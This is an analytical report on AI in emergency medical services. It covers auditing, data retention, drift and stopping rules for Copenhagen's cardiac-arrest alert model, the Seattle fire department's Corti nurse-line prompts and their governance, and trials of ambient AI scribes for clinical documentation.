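Without a dated copy of the instructions for responding to alerts, nobody can judge afterwards whether a dispatcher followed them. Published accounts of Copenhagen's instructions differ. According to Blomberg and colleagues, dispatchers who accepted an alert had to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle at once. Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues (2021), in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, write that dispatchers had to repeat the questions about consciousness and breathing.

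The Copenhagen trial stored the exact time of every alert, including those that dispatchers ignored or never saw. Alert times show whether a dispatcher had a warning, but not why one came late or not at all.

### One missed arrest, reconstructed

Suppose a man calls about his mother, and the service's threshold is 0.70. The dispatcher sends an ambulance without lights and siren, and the crew finds the woman in cardiac arrest. A reviewer transcribes the audio by hand and runs the corrected text through the archived version of the classifier. The last column shows the results. The words and scores are invented.

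| Time | What people said | Recogniser's text | Score during the call | Score with correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0:31 | she won't wake up | she wont wake up | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 0:38 | she's making a gurgling noise | shes making a girl in noise | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 0:52 | is she breathing, yes | is she breathing yes | 0.27 | 0.46 |
| 1:10 | she's gone all grey | shes gone all grey | 0.52 | 0.71 |
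| 1:24 | it's only now and then, her breathing | its only now and then her breathing | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The warning appeared on the dispatcher's screen at 1:41. The dispatcher closed it at 1:44, asked nothing more about breathing and ended the call at 1:58.

Experienced dispatchers who read the corrected text suspect an arrest at 0:38, when the son mentions the gurgling. Given the same text, the classifier doesn't reach the 0.70 threshold until 1:10, so model error accounts for 32 seconds of delay. During the call the score passed 0.70 only at 1:24, and the reviewer can attribute the extra 14 seconds to the recogniser, which missed the word "gurgling". The warning then took 17 seconds to reach the screen because of a fault in the network or the display. The delays total 63 seconds, but there was still time to start CPR when the warning appeared. The dispatcher dismissed it after three seconds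 without making a check.

The audio contains no earlier check that would justify dismissing the warning. But the log might show that the dispatcher had seen only false warnings for weeks, in which case retraining that one person won't solve the problem.

The split between the causes is approximate, since a better classifier might have coped with the misheard word. Reviewers who know that the patient was in arrest are also likely to see clues in hindsight, so they should read the text mixed in with ordinary calls and without the outcomes. A service should analyse several dozen missed arrests this way before it decides what to repair, because the 17-second delay may have happened only once.

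### Who keeps the records, and for how long

The dispatch service should hold the main copy of the records, because it is responsible for the call and a supplier has an interest in how an investigation turns out. The service has an interest too, so neither should be able to alter an entry, and a second copy held by an outside body would help to settle disputes.

Nobody can rerun a call through the model from the logs alone. In Copenhagen, the emergency service owned the recordings and the company owned the model. Zicari and colleagues could neither rebuild the model nor test it themselves. The contract should therefore require the supplier to keep every released version of the model in working order, or deposit it with a third party, for as long as the service keeps the logs.

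The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short, because registries take time to complete their entries and lawsuits take years. Beekman (2026) reports in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* that the estate of a woman who called 911 in 2022 and never received care was still suing in 2026. Seattle's dispatchers had no live AI prompts when she called, but a similar lawsuit over a call handled with them would depend on four-year-old logs.

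European data protection law, however, requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and for no longer than they need it, a principle called data minimisation. Emergency recordings are extremely personal, and nobody can fully anonymise a voice. Zicari and colleagues asked how long the Copenhagen service would store its data, who could see them and in what form, and concluded that the service's description of its safeguards needed more detail on these points.

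The service should keep every call until it has been matched with the patient's outcome, because a missed cardiac arrest looks like any other call until then. Keeping only the calls with a warning would destroy the records of missed arrests, which are the most useful evidence. After matching, the service would keep full records of the arrests, the calls with a warning and a random 2 per cent of the rest. With Copenhagen's 130,000 calls a year and its rate of warnings, that comes to about 7,200 calls a year. The service can delete the scores and hospital-record links for the remaining calls, though it may have other reasons to keep the recordings. It can also replace patients' identity numbers with a code and store the key separately.

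### Matching calls with outcomes

Denmark gives every resident a personal identification number, which the Copenhagen researchers used to match calls with the national cardiac arrest registry. A service without such numbers can match calls with ambulance records by time and address, but with more errors. Danish researchers have since used registry data to study other dispatch decisions. ScienceNews.dk's *Study reveals major differences in emergency dispatch of community first responders* describes a study of 4,320 cardiac arrests in which dispatchers could have alerted volunteers living nearby. The researchers linked each arrest to the patient's age and sex, the location and the ambulance's response time, and found that even experienced staff differed substantially in how they used the volunteer alert system.

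A registry can't show whether every alert was correct. The Danish registry covers patients who received CPR or defibrillation from a bystander or an ambulance crew, so if the crew finds someone who has been dead for hours and doesn't attempt resuscitation, an alert in that call will probably count as false. Zicari and colleagues found that some patients were alive when the call began and collapsed during it. In other calls, the model gave an alert before the patient had any symptoms, and the patient was in arrest by the time the ambulance came. Such an alert looks like an impressive success when checked against the registry, but given what the caller had said so far, it may have been a false alarm that happened to come true. Reviewers therefore have to note when the arrest began.

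Visitors without a Danish number are harder to match. They presumably include many of the callers who speak no Danish, so the matched data may leave out some of the people for whom the software works worst.

The same data would help dispatchers, who at the time of the assessment had no structured way to learn from ambulance crews what had been wrong with the patient. Beekman reports that Seattle's fire department has no figures to share on whether its AI improves outcomes.

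### How few arrests a subgroup check rests on

Zicari and colleagues report that, according to Copenhagen's emergency service, the model missed more cardiac arrests when the caller spoke no Danish or had a heavy dialect. They give no numbers, and reliable ones are hard to get.

The model processed 1,110 arrests during the 16-month trial and flagged 85 per cent of them. Suppose that 33 of these calls (3 per cent) came from people who spoke little Danish, and that the model flagged 25 of the 33, or 76 per cent. With so few calls, the model's true sensitivity for this group could be anywhere from about 59 to 87 per cent, so there may be no real difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop from 85 to 75 per cent, the service would need about 113 arrests in the group. Region Hovedstaden, the regional authority for the Copenhagen area, put the number of cardiac arrests there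 at about 1,300 a year in 2017. Even if the software processed a call for every one of them, the service would need almost three years to collect 113 from this group.

A service that checks 20 subgroups should expect about one to look different by chance. It therefore has to choose the important comparisons in advance and combine its data with data from other centres.

The service can get an answer sooner from ordinary calls. In the example, the same 3 per cent would come to about 5,000 calls over the trial, enough to compare rates of false warnings. The service can also measure how many words the recogniser gets wrong for each accent, since this doesn't require arrests. Or it could have people with different accents read out transcripts of real arrest calls, so that only the voice changes. Readers are calmer than real callers, but a model that fails on their recordings is unlikely to do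 better on live calls.

Age and sex come from the registry, but someone has to record the caller's language or accent, so checking for unfairness means collecting more personal data. The published Copenhagen trial lists the caller's sex, relationship to the patient and distance from the patient, but not the caller's language. In Seattle, a 2019 memo warned that AI could introduce bias based on accent, disability and race. According to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026), the fire department had not addressed the warning when it began using the technology on live calls in 2023.

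### Drift and updates

Engineers call it drift when a model gets worse without any change to its software. A new telephone system may compress the sound differently, or an epidemic may bring more callers who mention breathing. Changing the dispatchers' script can have the same effect. The Copenhagen team explained that its model responds to questions together with their answers, so answering "yes" when asked if the patient is unconscious raises the probability. If dispatchers reword that question, the score may change even though the patients are the same.

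The Copenhagen model showed little sign of drift. Without retraining, it had almost the same sensitivity and specificity on live calls as on the 2014 recordings. The share of warnings that were correct fell from 20.9 to 17.8 per cent, but only because cardiac arrests had become rarer, falling from 0.85 to 0.66 per cent of the calls analysed. A service that monitored only the share of correct warnings would have wrongly concluded that its software had got worse.

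The number of warnings is the quickest figure to track because staff can count them without outcome data. Copenhagen's model flagged about 365 calls a month, or 3.5 per cent. Chance would rarely move that number by more than 40, so a drop to 310 would deserve attention within weeks. Sensitivity takes much longer to measure. With about 69 arrests a month, measured sensitivity can range from 77 to 93 per cent even if the true figure stays at 85. Even after a year, the estimate is uncertain by more than two percentage points either way.

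After every update, the service should replay a fixed set of recordings that the supplier has never used for training and compare the old and new versions call by call, because an overall accuracy figure can hide what the update made worse. Two versions may each find 85 per cent of arrests but miss different ones, and a new version that misses the calls with agonal breathing is a poor replacement. An early version of Copenhagen's system used background noise, and mistook passing buses and chairs scraping on the floor for agonal breathing. The developers then restricted the model to words, which reduced the false alarms but also excluded some sounds that had been good evidence of an arrest.

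Recordings made after launch are less suitable for training and testing than earlier ones. If a warning leads the dispatcher to ask about breathing again, the new question appears in the transcript, and a model trained on such calls may learn to recognise the effects of an earlier model's warnings. Seattle's supplier has used the city's calls to train the software it provides there, so the city would need to withhold some recordings from the company for testing.

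### The assessment of the Copenhagen system

Zicari and colleagues examined the Copenhagen system after it went into daily use in autumn 2020. They call their team independent, but they also call the work a self-assessment made jointly with the emergency service. Blomberg and Christensen, who ran the randomised trial, co-wrote the paper. The team excluded the supplier to avoid a conflict of interest and signed no confidentiality agreement, so it never saw how the model worked.

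The Z-Inspection method has three phases: setting up a team, assessing the system and making recommendations. About 30 specialists in medicine, law, ethics, social science and computing discussed how callers, dispatchers and crews would use the system in realistic situations. They described possible problems in their own words, then matched each one to the principles and requirements in the European Union's 2019 guidelines for trustworthy AI. Four groups did this separately, so that no single view would dominate, then merged their lists at a workshop.

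The team identified ten issues and nine tensions between values. It was unclear whether dispatchers should defer to an alert or had to justify ignoring one. The training calls might not represent all accents and languages, and the alerts came without reasons. The team also questioned the system's value, because the trial had found no significant improvement. The tensions included privacy against accuracy (more data may improve the model but expose more people's private information) and fairness against accuracy.

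The team classed eight of the nine tensions as true dilemmas, which any system for this task would face. That seems too strong for the tension between fairness and accuracy. Training on more calls from non-native speakers could improve both, and the team's own recommendations include better-balanced training data. Their discussion of human control is also debatable, because it leaves out the harm from obeying false alerts. They suggest that letting dispatchers ignore alerts will lead to deaths, because the model is more sensitive than they are. But in the trial, obeying the alerts would have meant 28 unnecessary full responses for each extra arrest recognised.

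They made five preliminary recommendations:

- Give dispatchers understandable reasons for an alert, such as the words that contributed most to it.
- Balance the training data, or tell dispatchers when a call is of a kind the model handles badly.
- Involve potential patients and callers in the redesign.
- Study how the dispatchers' questions affect the model's accuracy.
- Ask the authorities whether the system needs certification as a medical device, which it did not have.

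The assessment is most useful for what its interviews revealed, such as the missing certificate and the trouble with dialects. It is weaker as a test of the system. The team reproduced the trial's findings from an anonymised table of calls, but without audio it couldn't measure how well the recogniser worked for different speakers. It put off systematically checking claims until a later report, which does not seem to have appeared. The method also gives the team no power to make a service act on its advice.

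### Deciding in advance when to switch off

The team asked how much improvement would justify using such a system. Ideally, this would have been decided in Copenhagen before the trial, because staff who have put years into a system can see almost any result as a reason to continue. Instead, the software went into daily use after the trial ended but before its results appeared.

A service can avoid this by writing down its limits before launch. The figures below are illustrative and are for a centre that handles as many calls as Copenhagen's.

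| What happens | Response |
|---|---|
| The server stops, or warnings arrive more than five seconds late | Hide the warnings at once and tell dispatchers |
| Warnings fall below 3 per cent or rise above 4 per cent of calls in a month | Look for the cause within a week |
| The software flags fewer than 75 per cent of arrests in a month | Return to silent running until someone finds the cause |
| Dispatchers recognise fewer of the unflagged arrests than before launch | Hide the warnings and retrain staff |
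| Nobody has demonstrated a benefit after two years | Switch the software off |

Limits like these will sometimes be wrong. If true sensitivity stays at 85 per cent, chance alone will trigger the 75 per cent rule in about one month in a hundred. If sensitivity has fallen to 75 per cent, the rule has only about an even chance of detecting the fall in any given month, so the service should also check sensitivity over longer periods. A false trigger does little harm if dispatchers have kept their skills, because they can work as they did before while silent running continues to collect data.

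Somebody outside the project should have the authority to apply the rules. Without agreed limits, people start to argue about the system only after something has gone wrong. In November 2026, almost three years after the live prompts began, experts in Seattle were calling for the city to suspend its system until it had completed a public evaluation.

### Software that reviews completed calls

Similar software can check calls after they end. Seattle's fire department at first used Corti's AI only for this, assistant chief Chris Lombard told Beekman. Staff could review only a small percentage of medical calls, but the software could check many more to see whether dispatchers had asked the right questions. Boston's emergency medical service uses it for the same purpose, according to Corti. Neither service seems to have published figures on how often these checks are wrong.

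Software can check far more calls than supervisors can. In a centre with 65 dispatchers and 130,000 calls a year, each dispatcher handles an average of 2,000 calls. If supervisors listen to 12 randomly chosen calls per dispatcher, they hear 0.6 per cent of the total. A dispatcher who forgets to ask about breathing in 5 per cent of calls has a 54 per cent chance of making no such mistake in those 12. Software that checks all 2,000 calls would have about 100 omissions to find.

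The system would also report omissions that never happened. Suppose it fails to detect 10 per cent of the questions that dispatchers ask. Out of 2,000 required questions, a dispatcher who asks them all will appear to have left out 200, and one who forgets 100 will appear to have left out about 290. But if the system has more trouble with one dispatcher's accent and misses 14 per cent, that dispatcher will appear to have left out 280 even after asking every question. The service can find this bias only by having people listen to a sample of each dispatcher's reported omissions.

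Scoring can also change how people work. A dispatcher who knows that software is checking for the breathing question may read it out word for word and pay less attention to the answer. That dispatcher could score well for following the script but fail to recognise a cardiac arrest.

Ranking dispatchers by the cardiac arrests they recognise would be no fairer, because each Copenhagen dispatcher handles only 10 to 20 a year. Someone who recognises 77.5 per cent in the long run could easily recognise from 8 to 14 out of 15 in a particular year. The Copenhagen researchers chose not to compare individual dispatchers, partly because the numbers were small and partly to keep the dispatchers cooperating with the research.

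It is reasonable to let the software choose calls for a supervisor to hear, and to let dispatchers see and contest what it reports about them. No one should be disciplined because of a score alone. The European Union's AI Act lists software that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. Lombard says Seattle's dispatchers face no penalty for ignoring a live prompt. That promise holds only if reviews of completed calls don't count ignored prompts against them either.

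## Seattle: prompts that send callers to a nurse line

Unlike a cardiac arrest warning, a live prompt in Seattle suggests that the caller may not need an ambulance at once and could go to a nurse line, so a false prompt can do more harm than a missing one. Most of what the public knows about these prompts comes from an investigation by The Seattle Times. Reporter Daniel Beekman began asking the fire department about them two months before it confirmed their use in late May 2026, and the paper published his findings on 14 June.

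### From a data agreement to live prompts

Corti began listening to Seattle's calls before the pandemic to test whether its software could detect cardiac arrests. In 2019 the fire department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement that described an application that would analyse voices, listen for intonation and train itself on real 911 calls.

That same year, a city official warned the department about the risks. The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026), a reprint of a later Seattle Times article, describes her as a technology officer who knew of research on bias in AI and worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions. NewsBreak's *Experts urge review of AI now used*, a machine-written summary, identifies her as a former chief privacy officer of the city. In her memo, she warned of bias based on accent, disability and race.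 She advised the department to conduct equity reviews and plan how to share details with the public, but the department apparently did almost none of this.

The department also rebuilt its call-taking around Corti's software. A November 2021 Business Wire press release announced Corti Triage, which lets the department write and adjust the questions call-takers ask. Assistant chief Chris Lombard said the AI only checked completed calls at first, but Beekman quotes Corti's chief executive as writing that AI has given dispatchers in cities like Seattle real-time support since 2019. Lombard and the company may have been describing different products, because call-takers use the question script during calls even when no AI is advising them.

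The nurse line opened in 2022. American Medical Response (AMR), the city's ambulance contractor, runs it from Texas. Beekman explains in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. AMR normally faces penalties if its ambulances arrive late. In 2022 the fire department exempted nurse-ordered ambulances from the response-time standards, and the city stopped tracking how long callers wait for them.

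The live prompts followed in December 2023. Lombard said their purpose was to help dispatchers identify calls for the nurse line more consistently.

### What dispatchers see

When Corti's software classifies a call as suitable for the nurse line, a message appears on the dispatcher's screen. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins told the city council that the message depends on "the words that the caller is using, the pace, the tone, the tenor". The dispatcher can transfer the caller or ignore the message, and the department says there is no penalty for ignoring it.

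Scoggins may have been speaking loosely. If he was right, the Seattle software uses tone and pace as well as words, unlike the Copenhagen model, which its developers restricted to words. Tone and pace are poor evidence that a caller can wait, since slow or slurred speech can come from a disability, a second language or a stroke.

In *In Seattle, 911 Uses “AI” to Process Your Calls*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) object that speech software works less well for people with some accents, of some ages or with some disabilities, and tends to work best when people are calm. Bender, a computational linguist, had for years used transcription in emergency services as her nightmare example. They acknowledge that Seattle's use avoids one common problem, since the software doesn't have to get street names right, but they would still like the city to end the contract.

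Recognition errors are also more dangerous here than in a cardiac arrest system. If that system misses the word "gasping", the dispatcher gets no warning and handles the call as they would without the system. But if a caller to Seattle's 911 mentions a swollen ankle and a tight chest, and the recogniser misses the word "chest", the remaining text describes a minor complaint. The error could then trigger a prompt to transfer the caller to the nurse line.

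The dispatcher heard the word and can ignore the prompt. Emily Brice of Northwest Health Law Advocates, a non-profit group, told Beekman that a person should always make the final decision, and that incentives to agree with the AI could weaken this protection. A dispatcher who has almost no ambulances left has an incentive to accept the prompt even if nobody would punish a refusal.

### What the results can show

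In a 2024 press release from Corti, the fire department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the prompts with a 50 per cent increase in calls sent to the nurse line. When The Seattle Times asked, the department corrected the figure to 32 per cent. Corti said the increase was in line with the department's protocols.

The 32 per cent increase in transfers suggests that dispatchers respond to the prompts, but this is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Demand was rising, and if the number of medical calls grew by 10 per cent over the same period, the share of callers transferred rose by only 20 per cent. Dispatchers may also have been getting used to the nurse line, which was still fairly new.

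The figure also doesn't show whether the right callers were transferred. Suppose that 3 per cent of the original 1,000 needed an ambulance quickly, compared with 10 per cent of the extra 320. Dangerous transfers would roughly double, from 30 to 62, while the overall error rate would rise only from 3 to 4.7 per cent. An evaluation therefore has to look at the additional transfers separately.

The stated purpose of the prompts was to make dispatchers use the nurse line at more similar rates, but according to Beekman, Sayre told a symposium in 2025 that this hadn't happened. Transfers can increase without dispatchers' rates becoming more similar. For example, if one dispatcher transfers 6 per cent of callers and another 12 per cent, and both transfer a third more, their rates become 8 and 16 per cent, and the gap between them grows from 6 to 8 percentage points.

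This result is mildly reassuring about human control. If every dispatcher had followed nearly every prompt, their transfer rates should have become more similar, so some dispatchers are probably still using their own judgement. More similar rates would not have proved that decisions were better, because dispatchers can all make the same mistake.

Sayre nevertheless told the symposium that the department had "validated that this AI system can work" and that the next step was to use it for more serious calls. The reported results don't support that conclusion, because dispatchers did not become more consistent and Lombard had no figures to share on whether callers were better or worse off. A mistaken transfer would also be more dangerous for a sicker caller.

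The city does not collect the most important evidence of harm, which is how many callers sent to the nurse line later need an ambulance and wait too long for it. The department can count the ambulance trips it avoids at first, but if a caller then waits six hours for an ambulance that a nurse has ordered, its figures show only a transfer to the nurse line. Scoggins told the council that such calls are "now out of our system" and that AMR has to track them. KIRO 7's *Humans must be in the loop* (2026) also reports that he acknowledged the department doesn't track calls after transfer.

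The value for money is equally unclear. The city pays Corti about $260,000 a year, but the department couldn't give The Seattle Times a detailed account of the spending.

### A death before the prompts began

Pamela Hogan, 71, died before the live prompts existed, though some summaries of the case blame the software for her death. She called 911 in 2022 and was transferred to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance, although she called back several times, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate sued the city and AMR, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026.

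OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the software as having contributed to at least one wrongful death lawsuit. If the entry refers to Hogan's case, the live prompts can't have contributed, because they began at least a year after her call. A GeekWire summary gives both dates correctly but mentions the death soon after describing the AI, so a quick reader could easily connect the two.

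Hogan's case is evidence about the nurse line. The city's time standards still don't apply to ambulances that nurses order, so if a prompt leads to a mistaken transfer, another caller could be left waiting as she was.

### Callers who cannot opt out

The department did not tell callers that AI was analysing their calls, and its website had no notice about it. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Beekman that people with a medical emergency have no alternative to 911. He also argued that anyone wrongly sent outside the 911 system has a right to know how it happened. Bender and Muldowney think a notice would not have secured consent, because a 911 caller is in no position to give it.

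A recorded announcement at the start of every call would also delay help for cardiac arrest patients. The department could instead publish a notice on its website and have dispatchers tell callers they transfer that a computer suggested the nurse line, and how to ask for an ambulance if the problem gets worse. For its note-taking pilot, by contrast, the department says in its *2026 Privacy Impact Assessment* (2026) that crews will tell patients about the software and leave it off if a patient objects.

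Corti says it doesn't own Seattle's data and isn't allowed to use them to train models for other customers. This limits what the company can do with the recordings but gives callers no say in how the software affects their care.

Public review before a technology is introduced matters more when people can't refuse it. Seattle's surveillance ordinance requires such a review for technologies that observe or analyse people in ways likely to raise concerns about social justice. The city has not assessed the Corti prompts under the ordinance. Jevan Hutson, who directs a technology law clinic at the University of Washington, doesn't see how the department could avoid a review. He doesn't oppose all use of AI on 911 calls, but thinks the governance is too weak given the stakes.

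The ordinance covers analysis as well as observation. This weakens the best argument against a review, which is that the city has long recorded 911 calls and the recordings are already partly public. The City Auditor has also reviewed other software that advises the same dispatchers. *Surveillance Technology Usage Review* (Garcia and Jones, 2022) examined the department's dispatch software, which recommends the type of unit to send. Since that software was reviewed, it would be odd to exempt software that recommends a nurse line instead of an ambulance.

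A review could also have brought the concerns in the 2019 memo to the council. The ordinance requires the city's chief technology officer to report to the council each year on surveillance technology and equity, according to Seattle Information Technology's *Surveillance Technology Community Equity Impact Assessment and Policy Guidance Report* (2025). A separate city policy on AI, described by The Urbanist, requires employees to complete a racial equity assessment before they use AI in a new way. Extending the prompts to more serious calls would presumably count as a new use.

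### The council's questions and the November memo

In September 2026 the council's public safety committee questioned fire officials about the nurse line and the AI. Scoggins said the nurse line was meant to help the department handle a rapidly rising number of calls with a limited number of units. This is a serious argument, because an ambulance at a minor call can't go to a cardiac arrest. Scoggins also stressed that dispatchers make the final decision, an approach councilmember Rob Saka welcomed.

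The department describes its introduction of AI on live calls as conservative. It first used AI on completed calls, and the live prompts concern only callers who seem to have minor problems. Not starting with the sickest patients was cautious, but the prompts are safe only if these callers' problems really are minor, and the department has published no evidence on how often they are.

Bob Kettle, who chairs the committee, mainly wanted better oversight of the ambulances that nurses order. He suggested that the city track the waits and consider setting time standards, as some other cities do. AMR signed a new five-year contract in 2025 and would have to agree to any change before it ends. Scoggins told Beekman that the department had not yet asked the company.

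In early November, when The Seattle Times reported on the 2019 memo, researchers and civil rights experts called for the live prompts to be suspended. City officials replied, according to NewsBreak, that dispatchers make the final decisions and are trained in fairness. Such training may reduce a dispatcher's own bias, but it can't stop a speech recogniser from making more errors with some accents.

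If the city suspended the prompts, dispatchers could still transfer callers to the nurse line, as they did before December 2023. The city would lose whatever ambulance time the prompts save, but nobody has published a measurement of that time. The city could also keep the software running without showing its prompts to dispatchers, which would protect callers from bad prompts and still provide data for an evaluation.

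The mayor's office has promised a public update in early 2027 and a framework for AI that will include a way to reassess uses the city has already authorised. UW Medicine, the University of Washington's health system, is evaluating the prompts. It does not seem to have published results or a timetable by early November 2026, and no later decision by the city has come to light.

### The missing steps

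The department could have taken each of these steps earlier:

| Step | When it was possible | What the city would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| Test the software with different accents and disabilities | From 2019, on recorded calls | Which callers it was likely to misjudge |
| Track waits after transfer | From 2022, when the nurse line opened | How long callers waited before the prompts began |
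| Review the prompts in public | Before December 2023 | Whether residents and the council accepted this use |
| Decide what would count as success | Before December 2023 | Whether a 32 per cent increase was a good result |
| Publish an evaluation | Before planning to cover more serious calls | Whether the existing prompts were safe |

Tracking wait times probably mattered most, because it would have revealed harm from mistaken transfers whether or not AI was involved. Those times can't be recovered from the city's own records now, so UW Medicine will need AMR's records.

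### What UW Medicine would need to measure

The evaluation first has to establish which callers needed an ambulance. Clinicians could listen to a sample of calls without knowing whether a prompt had appeared, and compare their judgement with ambulance, hospital and death records. The sample should include calls that triggered a prompt but stayed in the 911 system. Otherwise, the evaluators would miss dangerous prompts that dispatchers rejected.

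They should measure the wait from the first 911 call until someone treats the patient. Measuring from when the nurse orders an ambulance would leave out the time on the nurse line. They should count a repeat 911 call as part of the same case, since it may be the first sign that the transfer was a mistake.

To measure the prompts' effect, the department could show half of them at random and suppress the rest, as in the Copenhagen trial. The evaluators would have to compare all the flagged callers in each group. Comparing only those who were transferred would be misleading, because the prompts influence who is transferred. If 2 per cent of flagged callers suffer a dangerous delay without a prompt, the trial would need about 3,800 flagged calls in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase to 3 per cent. It would also need a rule for stopping early if the prompts were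 clearly causing harm.

The evaluators should also report how often each dispatcher follows correct prompts and how often each follows wrong ones. This would help explain why the prompts did not make dispatchers more consistent.

The most useful figure for the concerns in the 2019 memo is the share of callers who needed an ambulance but whose calls triggered a prompt to transfer them to the nurse line. The evaluators should compare this share and the speech recogniser's accuracy across accents, languages and disabilities, and include calls made through an interpreter.

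The department's main argument for the nurse line is that it frees units for people who need them more. To test whether the prompts help with this, the evaluators would have to measure whether ambulances reach urgent patients sooner when the prompts are on. They would need a separate comparison, for instance between weeks with and without prompts, because an ambulance freed by one call may go to a patient in the other group.

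## Documentation and staff workload

Seattle's fire department also planned to try Corti's listening software for its ambulance crews' paperwork, in a pilot of at least six months due to start in August 2026. This kind of software, called an ambient scribe, listens to a clinical encounter and drafts the note for the clinician to check. Its main purpose is to save staff time and effort. But a mistake in the draft can enter the patient's record and mislead whoever treats the patient next, so how much the software saves depends on how long staff take to find the mistakes.

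### From conversation to record

The clinician starts a phone app at the beginning of the visit, and a speech recogniser transcribes the conversation, much as it would an emergency call. A large language model then picks out the facts that belong in a medical note and arranges them under headings such as history, examination and plan. The clinician corrects the draft and files it. In the clinics described in *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, the draft was usually ready less than a minute after the visit.

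Unlike a cardiac arrest warning system, an AI scribe has to know who is speaking. If the patient's daughter says "I take warfarin", the scribe shouldn't add the drug to the patient's record. According to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients*, Singapore General Hospital built a scribe that labels the speaker and language of each word, because conversations there can mix several languages.

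The model also has to discard most of the transcript. Ten minutes of talk comes to about 1,500 words, and the note might need 200. The model can therefore leave out an important fact even when the transcript is perfect.

### Seattle's ambulance pilot

Seattle's crews usually write their findings on paper and later type them into ESO, a record system that the city's ambulance contractor and hospitals also use. The Seattle Fire Department expects the app to save time, correct the spelling of medicines and reduce private abbreviations. It also expects the app to record more accurate times for blood pressure and pulse readings. Crews now estimate those times because they can't write while measuring.

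The department's privacy assessment describes these steps:

1. A crew member tells the patient about the software, starts it on a city phone and takes notes by hand as before.
2. The app produces a transcript, which the crew member corrects.
3. A language model puts certain facts, such as blood pressure, medicines and the main complaint, into a template and links them to the transcript.
4. The crew member checks the template and corrects it.
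5. The crew member copies the text and pastes it into ESO, which has no direct connection to the app.

The order of the checks may change during the pilot. The department treats the handwritten notes as the "source of truth", which is a sensible safeguard because the crew writes them without the software. If the notes record a blood pressure of 90 and the draft records 190, somebody can notice the mismatch.

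Under this rule, the crew still has to write everything down, so the app can save only typing. If the app puts a blood pressure reading at 14:02 and the paper has 14:05, the paper's time stands, although the department expects the app to record times more accurately. The app's time isn't perfect either, because it marks when somebody said the reading aloud, and the app misses any reading that nobody says. It would make more sense to trust the paper for values and the app for times.

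The two checks may also protect less than they seem to, because the same tired person may do both, and someone who has just corrected the transcript is likely to expect a correct draft. Copying by hand keeps unapproved text out of the official record but introduces the risk of pasting text into the wrong field or the wrong patient's file.

When asked on the assessment form which measures will determine whether the pilot works, the department named none. It said only that it and Corti will do any analysis together. The assessment recommends asking crews for feedback before and after the pilot, which is worthwhile but would be a poor way to measure time.

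### When checking cancels the saving

Suppose a crew talks with a patient for 10 minutes and then needs 12 minutes to type the record. The times in the table are invented, except for the 6 minutes it takes to read a 1,500-word transcript at 250 words a minute.

| Minutes per patient | Without the app | With both checks | Checking only the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient and start the app | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
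| Read and correct the transcript | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Check the draft against the paper notes | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Copy the draft into the record | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Type everything else | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 14 | 8 |

The draft saves the crew eight minutes of typing per patient, but the new steps take ten minutes with both checks, so the crew loses two minutes overall. If the crew skips the transcript check, it saves four minutes overall.

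Skipping the transcript is risky because a missing fact is harder to spot than a wrong one. The links lead from items in the draft back to the transcript, so an allergy left out of the draft would have no link. As a compromise, the crew could search the transcript only for numbers, medicines and allergies. If that took two minutes, the app would still save two minutes.

Simulated primary care visits suggest that AI scribes can make documentation much faster without shortening the visit by much. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation took 36.3 per cent of the encounter without a scribe and 11.2 per cent with one. Encounters with a scribe were shorter on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

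In a small palliative care pilot, *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, the doctor recorded after each visit how long it took to edit the AI's note and how long it took to dictate and edit one without the AI. Seattle's crews could make the same comparison for a sample of patients, but they should alternate which note they do first, because the second is easier to write.

### What the randomised trials found

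Two randomised trials of ambient scribes in outpatient clinics came out in late 2025. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac, Turner and colleagues assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, its rival Nabla, or no scribe. After two months, writing time measured from computer logs had fallen by 9.5 per cent with Nabla (95 per cent confidence interval 1.8 to 17.2) and by 1.7 per cent with DAX, compared with the control group. The DAX result could easily be chance.

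The physicians used the scribes in only about three in ten visits. If all the time Nabla saved came from those visits, and they were otherwise typical, it cut the writing time in them by about a third. The trial is weaker evidence that Nabla is the better product. The preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, reports a difference of 7.8 per cent in a direct comparison of the two, which is on the border of statistical significance.

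Physicians with either scribe reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load. Task load fell by 39.9 points on a 400-point scale with DAX and by 31.7 with Nabla, but the confidence interval for Nabla just included zero. A 2026 review, *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, nevertheless presents both reductions as clearly significant. The trial's preprint said that scribes led to modest improvements in burnout, while the published article calls these potential improvements that larger trials need to confirm.

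The second trial tested a scribe from the company Abridge on 66 clinicians at the University of Wisconsin. All of them eventually received it, but the researchers randomly assigned each one to one of three starting dates, six weeks apart. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that time spent on notes fell by about 22 minutes per eight-hour day, or 20 after the researchers removed a few extreme values. According to the paper, Abridge did not fund the work.

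Work outside normal hours also seemed to fall, but the reduction was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the top 3 per cent of values. They did this because converting the logs to a standard working day had produced some implausible values.

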